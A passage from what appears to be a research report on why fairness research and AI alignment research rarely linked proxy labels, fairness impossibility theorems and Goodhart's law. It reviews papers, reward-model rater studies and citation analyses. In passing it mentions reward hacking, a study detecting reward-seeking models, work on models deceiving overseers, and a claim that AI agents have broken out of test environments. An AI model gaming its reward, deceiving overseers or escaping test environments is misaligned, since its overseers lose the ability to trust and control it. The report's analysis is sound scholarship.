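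Reward models also depend on the people whose judgments they learn to predict. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two similarly dangerous requests about a nuclear reactor. When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that optimizing harder against such data produces a model "fit more tightly to our measurement error".

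The less consistent raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which helps explain the changed verdicts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, since someone who calls almost everything very harmful will also look consistent. Consistency tests also cannot detect people who reliably apply different meanings of "helpful".

Automated judges have a similar weakness, because they can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 language models that judge other models' answers. Two that companies already use gave nearly the same verdicts on repeated runs, but the order of the answers strongly influenced those verdicts.

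Predictive validity is also a problem. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that scores on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, did not always predict how well RLHF would work. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites several studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily produce better language models. In the Nemotron experiments, a small reward model led the language model to write longer and longer answers, while a larger one kept their length much more stable. Coston's test could be adapted to this fault by checking whether a reward model predicts an answer's quality better than it predicts its length.

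Researchers have yet to show that such tests improve the final product. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would produce better reward models. The tests also need validation. Højmark and colleagues warn that their method might find no reward-seeking in a new model because of a poor experimental setup.

### Optimization theory for risk scores

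A typical fairness audit examines one finished model at the cutoff in use. Theories of over-optimization ask what happens as selection becomes stricter or a model improves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe Goodhart's law as the effect of keeping only the cases that score highest on a proxy, which is what a hospital does when it picks patients above the 97th percentile. If errors may be heavy-tailed, their rule of thumb for the smallest safe share is

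smallest share = √(1/ρ² − 1)

where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal. Selecting the top 3% would require a correlation above 0.999, which is surely out of reach for cost and health.

The rule is too cautious to use as it stands. It estimates when a higher score may stop indicating greater need among the people selected, but selection can still do much better than chance after that point, as the cost score did. The rule also assumes that the proxy's error is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. They find that dependence does not change the kind of effect when both the goal and the error have light tails, but construct a case of over-optimization with a heavy-tailed error. A few patients cost far more than the rest, so a cost score might be such a case. A hospital could check by comparing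 patients' average illness at the 95th, 97th and 99th percentiles of the score.

Developers of risk scores could also borrow the practice of tracking an outside measure during training. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a cost model with fewer inputs selected more patients with high needs. A developer could add inputs in stages, check the health of the selected patients each time, and stop when the model began selecting fewer patients with high needs, even if its cost forecast was still improving.

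Recent work has made less progress in this direction than on validity tests for AI benchmarks. The closest attempt is *PROXIMA* (2026), which evaluates proxies in online experiments, where companies often use a quick measure in place of a slow one. It looks for groups of users for which the proxy points in the wrong direction, and suggests that a proxy that works well overall but fails in particular groups may be an early sign of Goodhart's law.

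## Work that did connect fairness with misspecified objectives

Between 2019 and 2023, a handful of works connected fairness with misspecified objectives. The writers included a digital rights technologist, a science writer, economists and fairness researchers, and they rarely cited one another.

### Impossibility theorems and uncertain objectives

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argued that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people should not have an objective function in the strict sense, meaning a rule that ranks every possible outcome. His examples included autonomous weapons, criminal risk scores and systems that allocate doctors' time.

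He took his main theorems from population ethics, the part of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem, by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, shows that four plausible principles contradict each other. In this illustration, a welfare of 1, 2 or 3 means a life barely worth living:

1. In world 1, everyone has a welfare of 100.
2. World 2 raises those people to 101 and adds a great many others at 1. It is no worse than world 1, because the original people gain and the added lives are worth living.
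3. World 3 has as many people as world 2, all at 2. If world 2 added enough people, world 3 is at least as good, because it is equal.
4. World 4 raises everyone in world 3 to 3, so it is better than world 3.

By the fourth principle, some population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living. If world 1 is that population, it is at least as good as world 4. The comparisons then form a cycle, so no consistent ranking can satisfy them all.

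Eckersley proposed making the system uncertain about its objective. Suppose it gives each possible ranking a probability. Every ranking violates at least one comparison in the circle, so the probabilities of violating each comparison add up to at least 1. With n comparisons, at least one is violated with a probability of 1/n or more, which is 25% here. If the system can instead leave comparisons undecided, it must do so for at least two. Such a system could ask a person to decide when no option was clearly best. Eckersley also conjectured, but did not prove, that powerful systems certain of an open-ended objective would almost always try to disempower others.

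Eckersley's paper cites Chouldechova and Kleinberg and colleagues on fairness, and alignment work on learning goals from human feedback and on the risks of advanced AI. But it mentions the fairness theorems in only one sentence, as further examples of conflicting objectives. The analogy is looser than this suggests, because no consistent ranking of outcomes satisfies all of Arrhenius's principles, whereas the fairness theorems show only that no score can meet certain criteria together when base rates differ. A court could still rank the available scores consistently, for instance by adding up each score's gaps between groups. Eckersley's proofs therefore don't carry over to fairness. His practical advice might, since a city unsure how much each gap matters could reasonably want a person to settle close cases.

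### Metrics as proxies

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, started from deployed systems and came closer to the problem of proxy labels. They argued that because most AI works by optimizing a metric, it should worsen the harm described by Goodhart's law.

Thomas and Uminsky took one example from a 2017 paper in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the facts in medical records that best predicted a stroke. Strong predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. A stroke appeared in the records only if the patient had gone to a doctor, received the right tests and been assigned a billing code. The model had largely learned to identify people who use a lot of health care. Thomas and Uminsky noted that insurance, time off work, child care and racial bias in diagnosis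 all affect who gets the code.

Their other examples include targets that people gamed. When England set targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients wait in queues of ambulances. According to official figures, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they had been.

Thomas and Uminsky drew on both alignment and AI ethics research. From alignment research, they cited Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms, a list of reward-hacking cases, and quantilizers, which choose at random among good actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. From AI ethics, they cited Model Cards and Datasheets for Datasets, two proposals for documenting models and data. They described reward hacking as a subset of the cases they studied, most of which involve people as well as algorithms.

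This is a clear statement that the problems belong together, but it groups two different faults under Goodhart's law. Hospitals changed their behavior to meet the waiting-time target, whereas the stroke label was a poor measure before anyone used it as a target.

Thomas and Uminsky recommended using several metrics at once, adding qualitative accounts, and involving the people a system affects. They did not discuss the impossibility theorems, which limit what several fairness metrics can achieve together. *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022), which cites their proposal, warns that metrics for the same risk can conflict and that choosing even one good metric is hard. Thomas also made the argument to a policy audience in a talk summarized in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), where she contrasted a company's diversity statistics with how it treats employees from underrepresented groups.

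### One book with both subjects

Later in 2020, Christian brought fairness and misspecified objectives under one name in *The Alignment Problem*. The first part covers biased data, fairness and transparency, with COMPAS as a main example. The second covers reinforcement learning and reward design, and the third covers how machines might learn what people value.

Christian made the connection mostly through stories and arrangement rather than a formal argument. A review on the Alignment Forum, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, said a knowledgeable reader could connect the chapters on rewards to specification gaming (another name for reward hacking), though the links were not always explicit.

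Readers could also focus on only the half of the book that interested them. Among the endorsements on Christian's website, Cathy O'Neil, a critic of harmful algorithms, praises the book's survey of the fairness community. James Barrat, who has written about AI as a threat to humanity, praises its treatment of governing AI safely. Wiblin and Harris (2021) published a podcast interview with Christian, *#92*, in which the headings named after his chapters run from "Shaping" to "Uncertainty" and none covers fairness. These are small signs, but they suggest that putting the subjects in one book did not make people treat them as one problem.

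### Predicting A while hoping for B

In notes on *The Alignment Problem*, one reader picks out the phrase "Rewarding A, while hoping for B". It comes from a 1975 essay by the management scholar Steven Kerr about organizations that reward one kind of behavior while hoping for another. Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but reward them mainly for research.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, adapted Kerr's title to prediction. They argued that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a larger scale. They considered this mechanism distinct from others in the literature on algorithmic bias, and harder to detect. The health risk score, for example, passed the test of calibration for cost despite its bias.

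In slides from May 2021, Mullainathan (2021) described the fault almost as an alignment researcher would. The algorithm had optimized the objective it was given, he wrote, "but that's not our full objective". He called the label the proximal cause and asked the deeper question of why anyone had chosen cost instead of health. The article itself appeared under economics subject codes for inequality, health and race, but not for incentives, which were Kerr's subject.

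Boettger and Greer (1994) criticized Kerr's essay in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, arguing that organizations often have to serve two contradictory goals, so it can be wise to reward one while hoping for the other. This defense is weaker for a predictive model. A professor rewarded for research may still care about teaching, but a model fitted to cost tracks health only where health helps to predict cost. A hospital that wants both has to put both into the label, as the repaired health score did.

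### Fairness metrics as targets

Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) made the fullest argument from Goodhart's law to fairness in *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*. They examined fairness-aware machine learning, which usually tries to make a model as accurate as possible while keeping a fairness metric within a set limit. They argued that anyone who does this must assume an exception to Goodhart's law, because the fairness metric has to remain a good measure after it becomes a constraint.

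Their argument begins with what makes a metric a good measure of fairness. Extending work by Hertweck and colleagues, they traced how inequality can arise at each step from a person's potential to the effect of a decision:

| Step | How inequality can arise |
|---|---|
| From potential to actual characteristics | Some people lack good schools or nutritious food |
| From characteristics to records | Managers give women lower appraisals than equally able men |
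| From records to predictions | The model is less accurate for one group |
| From predictions to benefit or harm | A needless treatment does more damage to people in poor health |

The right metric depends on where the inequality arose and on whether a positive prediction benefits everyone who gets it. Suppose one group has a higher rate of a disease because its members could not get nutritious food. Statistical parity would require a hospital to treat the same share of both groups, so the sicker group would get too little treatment. Statistical parity might be a reasonable way to compensate for unequal schooling in job interviews, which benefit any qualified applicant.

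Weerts and colleagues then asked what happens when an algorithm enforces a metric. They used a method by Hardt, Price and Srebro that gives each group its own cutoff and, where that is not enough, makes some decisions at random. A cutoff on a calibrated score implies a judgment about the costs of errors. If correct decisions cost nothing, the best cutoff is

cutoff = cost of a false positive / (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

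A cutoff of 20% treats a false negative as four times as bad as a false positive, and a cutoff of 50% treats them as equally bad. An algorithm that sets different cutoffs to equalize error rates may imply judgments like these that nobody made.

A disease example based on theirs shows how a model can satisfy a metric without helping anyone. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide who gets a preventive treatment with severe side effects. Groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 will get the disease, but the model is more accurate for group A and the hospital cannot improve it for group B. To equalize the error rates, the hospital follows the model for a random half of group A and treats a random 30% of the other half. On average, the results are:

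| | Treated, would get the disease | Missed, will get the disease | Treated needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A before | 90 | 10 | 90 |
| Group A after | 60 | 40 | 180 |
| Group B before and after | 60 | 40 | 180 |

The model now satisfies error-rate balance, statistical parity (24% of each group is treated) and predictive parity (the PPV is 25% in each group) at once. The impossibility theorems allow this because the groups have equal base rates. But the hospital misses 30 more people in group A and treats 90 more needlessly, and nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers call the objection to achieving equality this way the leveling-down objection.

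This is Goodhart's law in nearly its original sense. Before the hospital acted, the gap in error rates was a useful sign that the model served group B badly. The hospital then removed the gap without improving anyone's care, so the metric no longer revealed the problem.

The example doesn't count against every fairness objective. A hospital that tried to get the best result for the worse-off group would have had no reason to harm group A. Leveling down can also help someone when places are scarce. Weerts and colleagues point out that if an employer wrongly rejects someone from an advantaged group, the interview may go to someone from a disadvantaged one.

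They also describe an apparent exception to Goodhart's law. If biased managers lower every appraisal in a group by about the same amount, a suitably lower cutoff for that group corrects the bias. But if a disease is harder to detect in one group, a lower cutoff increases the number of people treated without showing who needs treatment. Both cases involve measurement bias, so a developer has to know what form the bias takes before choosing a correction.

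The argument would be familiar to alignment researchers, but Weerts and colleagues cited none of their work. Even in the 2024 revision, their references are to fairness research, political philosophy and related fields, and they cite Strathern for Goodhart's law.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, combined proxy labels, impossibility theorems and Goodhart's law in a single critique. They defined predictive optimization as using machine learning to predict future outcomes for individuals and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They found 47 potential examples in 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight for close study, including COMPAS and Impact Pro.

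Wang and colleagues raised seven objections to such systems. One is target-construct mismatch, the gap between the recorded outcome a model predicts and the construct its developers want to know about. Wang and colleagues argued that the construct may be hard to observe, the developers may not have stated their goal precisely, or the goal may have too many parts for a single variable, as in college admissions. The developers' aims may also differ from society's. For example, police may want to write as many speeding tickets as possible, while the public wants safer roads. Social scientists have long used proxies, but the paper's argument is that the gap matters more when a proxy is used to decide what happens to a particular person.

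Wang and colleagues kept this objection separate from Goodhart's law, which they limited to people gaming a system, citing Manheim and Garrabrant for this adversarial form. One example was a proposal to allocate donated kidneys by how many years of life a transplant would add. It was rejected partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, which would have weakened the incentive to protect their kidneys. For Impact Pro, Wang and colleagues found concrete evidence of target-construct mismatch but only partial or circumstantial evidence of gaming.

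"Against Predictive Optimization" concluded that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify each system before using it. It found evidence of every objection in all eight cases, though some of the evidence was circumstantial, and argued that technical changes could not remove the faults. The repair of the health score is a partial counterexample, because a new label removed most of the gap in illness while the model still used machine learning to predict individuals' futures. But the new label was also a proxy, and relabeling does not answer the other objections, such as the difficulty of appealing a decision.

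### Whether a shared line of research followed

If these works had begun a shared line of research, the later ones would probably cite the earlier ones. Their reference lists show little of this:

| Work | Alignment sources cited | Fairness or ethics sources cited | Earlier connecting works not cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eckersley | Work on learning goals from people and on risks from advanced AI | Chouldechova, Kleinberg and colleagues | |
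| Thomas and Uminsky | Manheim and Garrabrant, reward-hacking cases, quantilizers | Model Cards, Datasheets for Datasets | Eckersley |
| Weerts and colleagues | None | Chouldechova, Kleinberg and colleagues, Jacobs and Wallach | Eckersley, Thomas and Uminsky, Christian, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) |
| Wang and colleagues | Manheim and Garrabrant | Impossibility theorems, the health score study | Thomas and Uminsky, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), Weerts and colleagues |

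Thomas and Uminsky share two sources with Wang and colleagues: Manheim and Garrabrant's paper and the 2017 paper with the stroke example. The two groups seem to have reached similar conclusions from this material, without the later paper building on the earlier one.

Work on proxy labels continued within fairness research. Guerdan and colleagues presented their causal diagram in 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. Some fairness work has also adopted vocabulary from AI alignment. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* discusses cost as a proxy for health under the heading "value misalignment", but its evidence there is the Obermeyer study and a similar problem with kidney function estimates.

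Recent research on evaluating AI systems comes closest to a shared line of work. In *Measuring the right thing*, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025) use fairness as their worked example to argue that developers need to justify their choice of metrics. They argue that reporting every fairness metric doesn't avoid this choice, which also counts against relying on Thomas and Uminsky's first remedy alone. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's effects in the real world, draws on both traditions. It cites Thomas and Uminsky along with two other papers, one that treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social science measurement problem and one on evaluating the safety of AI systems in their social setting.

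Desai and colleagues' 2026 study of language model benchmarks connects the traditions through its authors, who include Jacobs, Wallach and Chouldechova. In their study of dialect, Mire and colleagues apply a fairness question to the reward models used in alignment. These projects make a shared line of research more plausible than it was in 2023, but it seems to come from measurement theory rather than from the earlier attempts to connect fairness with Goodhart's law or value alignment.

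## Why the connection was rarely made

Researchers have measured how far apart AI ethics and AI safety are, but they have not established why. They also have not counted how often anyone links proxy labels or the fairness theorems to Goodhart's law. The usual explanations of why people rarely made this connection are therefore mostly conjecture, though what researchers wrote and cited makes some more plausible than others.

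### How often papers engage with the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers, about half from AI ethics and half from AI safety. The ethics papers were the complete proceedings of two conferences, FAccT and AIES, from 2018 on. Safety research has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh extended an existing collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and individuals.

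A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement is how directly a paper deals with the other field's positions, and integration is how far it combines the two fields' concepts or methods. Scores below 3 count as low, which produces four classes:

| Class | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
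| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers were disengaged. Three quarters of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never mentioned the other field.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but a paper can score low without one. A paper on explaining loan decisions counts as disengaged if it never mentions loss of control. So does a paper that cites the other field only in passing, as 21% of the ethics papers and 34% of the safety papers did. The study also makes no comparison with other neighboring fields, so it is hard to say whether 95.4% is unusually high. A fairness paper that cites alignment work on Goodhart's law in a single sentence would probably also count as disengaged, so the scores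 can miss the kind of link this report discusses.

To check the language model, the researchers scored 272 of the papers themselves. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these figures partly reflect how persuasive its reasons were.

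They checked only 100 of the papers classed as disengaged. If 2% of all the papers in that class were misclassified, that would be 67 papers, more than the 59 counted as bridging, and a sample of 100 could easily include none of them. The count of bridging papers is therefore uncertain, though an error of this size would still leave well over 90% of papers disengaged.

The choice of conferences matters more for the history of fairness research. Chouldechova published her theorem in the journal *Big Data*, Kleinberg and colleagues presented theirs at a theoretical computer science conference, and the health score study appeared in *Science*. The ethics half of the collection includes none of these venues.

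### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and had a language model discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers. A paper's score was the share of its matches that were safety terms, so a paper with one safety term and two ethics terms scored a third and counted as mixed. An author's score was the same share, calculated over all their papers together.

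Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborative ties linked two safety authors or two ethics authors. The figure would have been about half if authors had chosen collaborators without regard to side.

The headline figure leaves out something important, which shows up when one compares it with the figures for each field. Of the ties involving a safety author, 73.5% were with other safety authors, and for ethics authors the share was 68.2%. Suppose every tie joins a safety or ethics author to another safety or ethics author. Then:

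1. For each tie across the divide, there are 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 ties within safety.
2. For each tie across the divide, there are 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 ties within ethics.
3. The share of ties within one side is (2.77 + 2.14)/(2.77 + 2.14 + 1), or 83.1%.

The match rules out a third category, yet 51% of the authors in the network were mixed. The calculation must have either dropped them or assigned each to one side. Dropping them would remove the people most likely to connect the fields, and assigning them would count people who publish on both subjects as working on only one. Either way, the figure doesn't support the study's statement that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics.

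Some of the agreement between co-authors' labels is also built in, because the same papers determine both the labels and the ties between authors. If two people write two safety papers together and nothing else, those papers make both of them safety authors and also link them as co-authors. The study tested its results by shuffling the labels among authors at random, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and shared papers, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% is built in.

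The keywords also add noise. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about auditing a hiring model. It also includes "Goodhart's law", so a fairness paper that uses the phrase appears closer to safety even if its authors have read no safety research.

Other results from the same network make the gap look smaller. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, against 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were connected, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also warn that a few people hold the fields together, since the best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two fields. That figure was 86.4% with random labels, so most of the dependence evidently comes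 from the structure of the whole network, where a few people write with many others.

The two studies used different methods on different papers and both found separation, so the divide is probably real. Its size is less clear, and papers on proxies and objectives could be more or less separate than the rest.

### Concerns the fields already share

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by the risks they address. Several risks appeared in both fields, including misspecified requirements, unsuitable metrics and benchmarks that do not measure what they should. But the categories are broad. The ethics papers under misspecification, for instance, mostly concern breakdowns in communication between people and AI systems, and biases that emerge after deployment. One researcher assigned the categories from titles and abstracts, with no independent check. The overlap therefore shows that researchers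 in both fields worry about systems that fail to do what people meant, but not that they recognize a common fault in labels and rewards.

The most direct contact was over value alignment. Reward modeling appeared in 25% of the bridging papers and 38% of the confrontational ones, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. Moral reasoning was about three times as common in each of the first two groups as in the disengaged papers. A typical bridging paper starts from a safety method, such as learning a reward from people's judgments, and discusses whose judgments to use. The confrontational papers tend to question whether anyone can combine conflicting values into one target.

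Of the 163 papers outside the disengaged class, about three quarters from each field discussed what an evaluation can establish. One safety study warned that a probe, a tool for reading a language model's internal states, might detect whether a sentence contains a negation instead of whether it is true. A psychologist would call that a failure of discriminant validity. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider a joint account of evidence and validity the largest opportunity for the two fields to work together.

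Bridging papers mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (47% versus 35%). But methods for measuring and reducing unfairness were less common in all three engaged classes (18% to 25%) than in disengaged papers (30%). These differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. If they are real, writers who engage with both fields discuss the harms that fairness researchers describe but leave out most of the technical work, presumably including the work on labels.

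### Six reference lists

Checking the reference lists of well-known works is more direct, though the sample here is very small. This table covers two works from alignment and four from fairness research.

| Work | References | References to the other field |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | 170 | 6 |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | 7 | 0 |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | 30 | 0 |
| Chouldechova | 32 | 0 |
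| *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* | 45 in the main text | 0 |
| Jacobs and Wallach | 55 | 0 |

For the fairness works, the last column gives the number of references on alignment, Goodhart's law or Campbell's law. None of the 162 references in the four lists is on any of these topics.

Timing is a partial excuse for the missed connection. Amodei and colleagues published in June 2016, so they could not have cited impossibility papers from that autumn. They cite six fairness works, all in a single line near the end of the paper about how to keep machine learning from discriminating. Kleinberg and colleagues cite three of the same six, so by 2016 both groups had read some of the same fairness research. But Kleinberg and colleagues had little time to notice an alignment agenda that was three months old.

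The later omissions are more telling. Social scientists had known Campbell's and Goodhart's laws for decades when Jacobs and Wallach wrote. Jacobs and Wallach mention neither law, though their account of consequential validity describes much the same effects as Campbell's. Manheim and Garrabrant do cite Campbell, whose essay warns about crime statistics, and they wrote two years after the argument over COMPAS had made arrest data notorious. They still used windmills, school tests and cobras as their own examples rather than arrest data.

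Six famous works are not a representative sample, and people can know a literature without citing it. A proper test would count how many of all the papers that cite the fairness theorems or the health score study also cite alignment work on misspecified objectives. It would then compare that number with the citation overlap between other pairs of subjects of similar size.

### Different words for one fault

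The simplest explanation is that researchers in each field could not find the other's work. Fairness researchers write about label bias and construct validity, and alignment researchers write about reward hacking and specification gaming, so a search using one field's terms misses the other's papers. The keyword lists that Roytburg and Miller drew from surveys of each field fit this explanation. The safety list includes "objective misspecification" and "reward hacking", the ethics list includes "fairness metrics" and "algorithmic bias", and neither includes "label bias" or "construct validity".

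But the fields also share important words. Researchers in both use "proxy", and the health score team blamed the algorithm's "objective function" in its conference abstract. The best evidence against this explanation is that Weerts and colleagues put Goodhart's law in their paper's title and still cited no alignment research. If vocabulary had been the main barrier, such a prominent shared term should have helped them find that research.

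That is only one case. A broader test would compare fairness papers that name Goodhart's law with papers that describe the same fault in other words. If the first group cites alignment work no more often than the second, vocabulary is probably a symptom of the divide rather than a cause.

### Different intellectual ancestors

Researchers tend to notice problems that resemble the ones they learned from. Chouldechova took calibration from the standards for educational and psychological testing, under which a well-calibrated test counts as free from predictive bias. She also drew on employment discrimination law and on decades of research comparing statistical predictions with clinical judgment. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* cites many works in medicine and health economics. Amodei and colleagues relied mostly on reinforcement learning, control theory and statistics, and their typical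 example of a failure involves a robot.

These lists are good evidence that the fields grew from different material, but weaker evidence that this kept them apart, because the material overlaps. Goodhart was an economist, and the short list in Manheim and Garrabrant includes his paper, Campbell's essay and an economist's book on policies that backfire. Amodei and colleagues turned to econometrics for models that specify only part of how data arise. Sendhil Mullainathan, also an economist, co-wrote both a paper proving an impossibility theorem and the health score study.

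Campbell connects the traditions even more closely, because each drew on a different part of his work. In 1959, long before he stated his law, he and the psychologist Donald Fiske introduced the tests of convergent and discriminant validity that Jacobs and Wallach later brought to fairness research.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes more from what researchers inherit from their disciplines than from disagreement about values, but they leave the question to anthropologists. If this inheritance is the main cause, people trained in economics or psychology should make the connection more often than computer scientists, but nobody seems to have checked whether they do.

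### Impossibility as a choice between values

The way researchers read the fairness theorems may have drawn attention away from specification. Kleinberg and colleagues present their result as a set of unavoidable trade-offs and say they do not intend to recommend how to settle them. Their example is a test for carriers of a disease that is more common in women, and they write that the trade-off is a fact about risk estimates, not medicine. A reader will naturally conclude that someone has to choose how to settle the trade-off, rather than that someone has stated an objective badly.

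Jacobs and Wallach go further and treat the whole dispute over definitions of fairness as a dispute about values. On this reading, the theorems belong to ethics and politics, and an engineer trying to specify a reward has no reason to study them.

The texts support this reading, but it can explain the missing connection only for the theorems, not for proxy failures, because a cost label that misstates illness involves no conflict between fairness criteria. If the moral reading were the main obstacle, work on proxies should cite alignment research more often than work on the theorems does. In the six reference lists, the two fairness works that concentrate on proxies cite no alignment research either.

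A researcher could also see both problems at once, as Chouldechova did. She called fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and in the same paper worried about using arrests as her label, citing FBI figures that police had cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She could easily have gone on to conclude that the objective was misspecified, but her paper didn't require that conclusion.

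### Different remedies

Fairness and alignment research seem to offer different tools to someone who wants to fix a problem. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* recommends changing a model's labels and leaving the fitting procedure alone, while alignment researchers more often change the training itself. A researcher trying to fix a bad cost label would have little immediate use for a penalty on KL divergence.

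The patterns in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh fit this explanation. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to adversarial attacks, which 20% of disengaged papers addressed. Participatory methods, which involve the people a system affects, appeared almost only in ethics research. Papers that cross the divide tend to discuss which values a system should serve and how to govern it, and avoid the engineering.

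However, the remedies are more alike than they look, since replacing a weak grader is much like replacing a bad label. Both fields also study how to elicit people's preferences. The difference in remedies would be a much weaker explanation if researchers who already use the same remedy still ignored each other, and a somewhat stronger one if citations between the fields increased after a method from one proved useful in the other.

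### Distrust, attention and money

Many people who write about the divide blame rivalry. Roytburg and Miller describe two complaints. Ethics researchers object that concern about human extinction takes money, talent and attention away from harms that marginalized people already suffer, and postpones justice until speculative dangers are gone. Safety researchers and engineers object that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model.

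Open hostility exists, mostly from ethics research toward safety research. Among ethics papers that mention safety research, 5.5% reject its framing outright, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that mention ethics research. One such ethics paper, from 2022, argued that fears about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. That argument is less convincing now that AI agents have broken out of test environments, but the objection about attention does not depend on what systems can do.

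Still, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only 32 confrontational papers in the whole collection. Distrust could lead writers to ignore the other field as well as attack it, but we can't tell from published papers whether a writer avoided the field, disliked it or never thought about it. Goodwill was not enough to prompt the connection, since Amodei and colleagues called research on fairness urgent and promising but did not explore the connection.

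The evidence on funding is weaker. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, which funds work on risks from advanced AI, supported one contributor to *Concrete Problems*. A foundation for health care management paid for the health score study. Different funders can keep researchers apart by sending them to different meetings and rewarding different results, but they may also be paying for work that was already separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that funding and lobbying may be the main drivers of confrontation, but they did not study either. Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. However, their data show who wrote with whom, and intellectual barriers would produce the same pattern.

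Interviews could help, and so could comparing what researchers cite before and after they receive money from a program that supports both fields. If they still cited only their own field afterward, funding would look less important as an explanation.

### Whose values an objective serves

Some ethics researchers would have a reason to keep their distance even if funding were plentiful and discussions were civil. Calling an objective misspecified assumes that there was a right one, without identifying who wanted it. To someone who first asks whose interests an objective represents, classifying the health score as reward misspecification makes a decision about who deserves care sound like a programming error.

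Jacobs and Wallach explain that arguing about values in mathematical terms can do harm, because it makes the argument harder to follow and join for the people a system is most likely to affect. They add that calling a scoring method objective, as the COMPAS documentation does, obscures the values built into it.

This is a serious objection, and it applies to alignment researchers who treat human preferences as a single function. But Jacobs and Wallach raised it about definitions of fairness, so it applies to the mathematics of fairness as much as to the mathematics of reward. They also did not conclude that researchers should stop measuring. The objection is a good reason to ask whose aim comes first, but it doesn't justify ignoring what optimization does to a proxy once people have agreed on an aim.

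Safety researchers can defend separation too. A group that concentrates on loss of control may make more progress than one that must address every harm, and much of its work, such as detecting a model that deceives its overseers, has no close counterpart in work on risk scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favor more bridging, accept that separate communities can pursue different lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. They also acknowledge that avoiding the dispute can protect research funding from political conflict. When the fields stay separate, though, researchers in one may rediscover what those in the other already know.

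### Differences that justify some of the silence

Perhaps researchers rarely connected the two problems because the problems are not that similar. A risk score does not search for ways to raise its own measure, and rewording an objective does not make incompatible fairness criteria compatible. A researcher who studied agents that exploit their rewards could reasonably have considered COMPAS a different subject.

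This explanation fits the theorems better than it fits proxy labels. A cost label is a wrong objective as Amodei and colleagues described it, and their description does not require an agent that games its reward.

It seems more likely that researchers never compared the problems than that they considered the connection and rejected it. None of the six works contains an argument that the problems are too different. Amodei and colleagues expected an overlap with fairness, and the four fairness works do not mention alignment. However, researchers seldom publish the comparisons they decide against.
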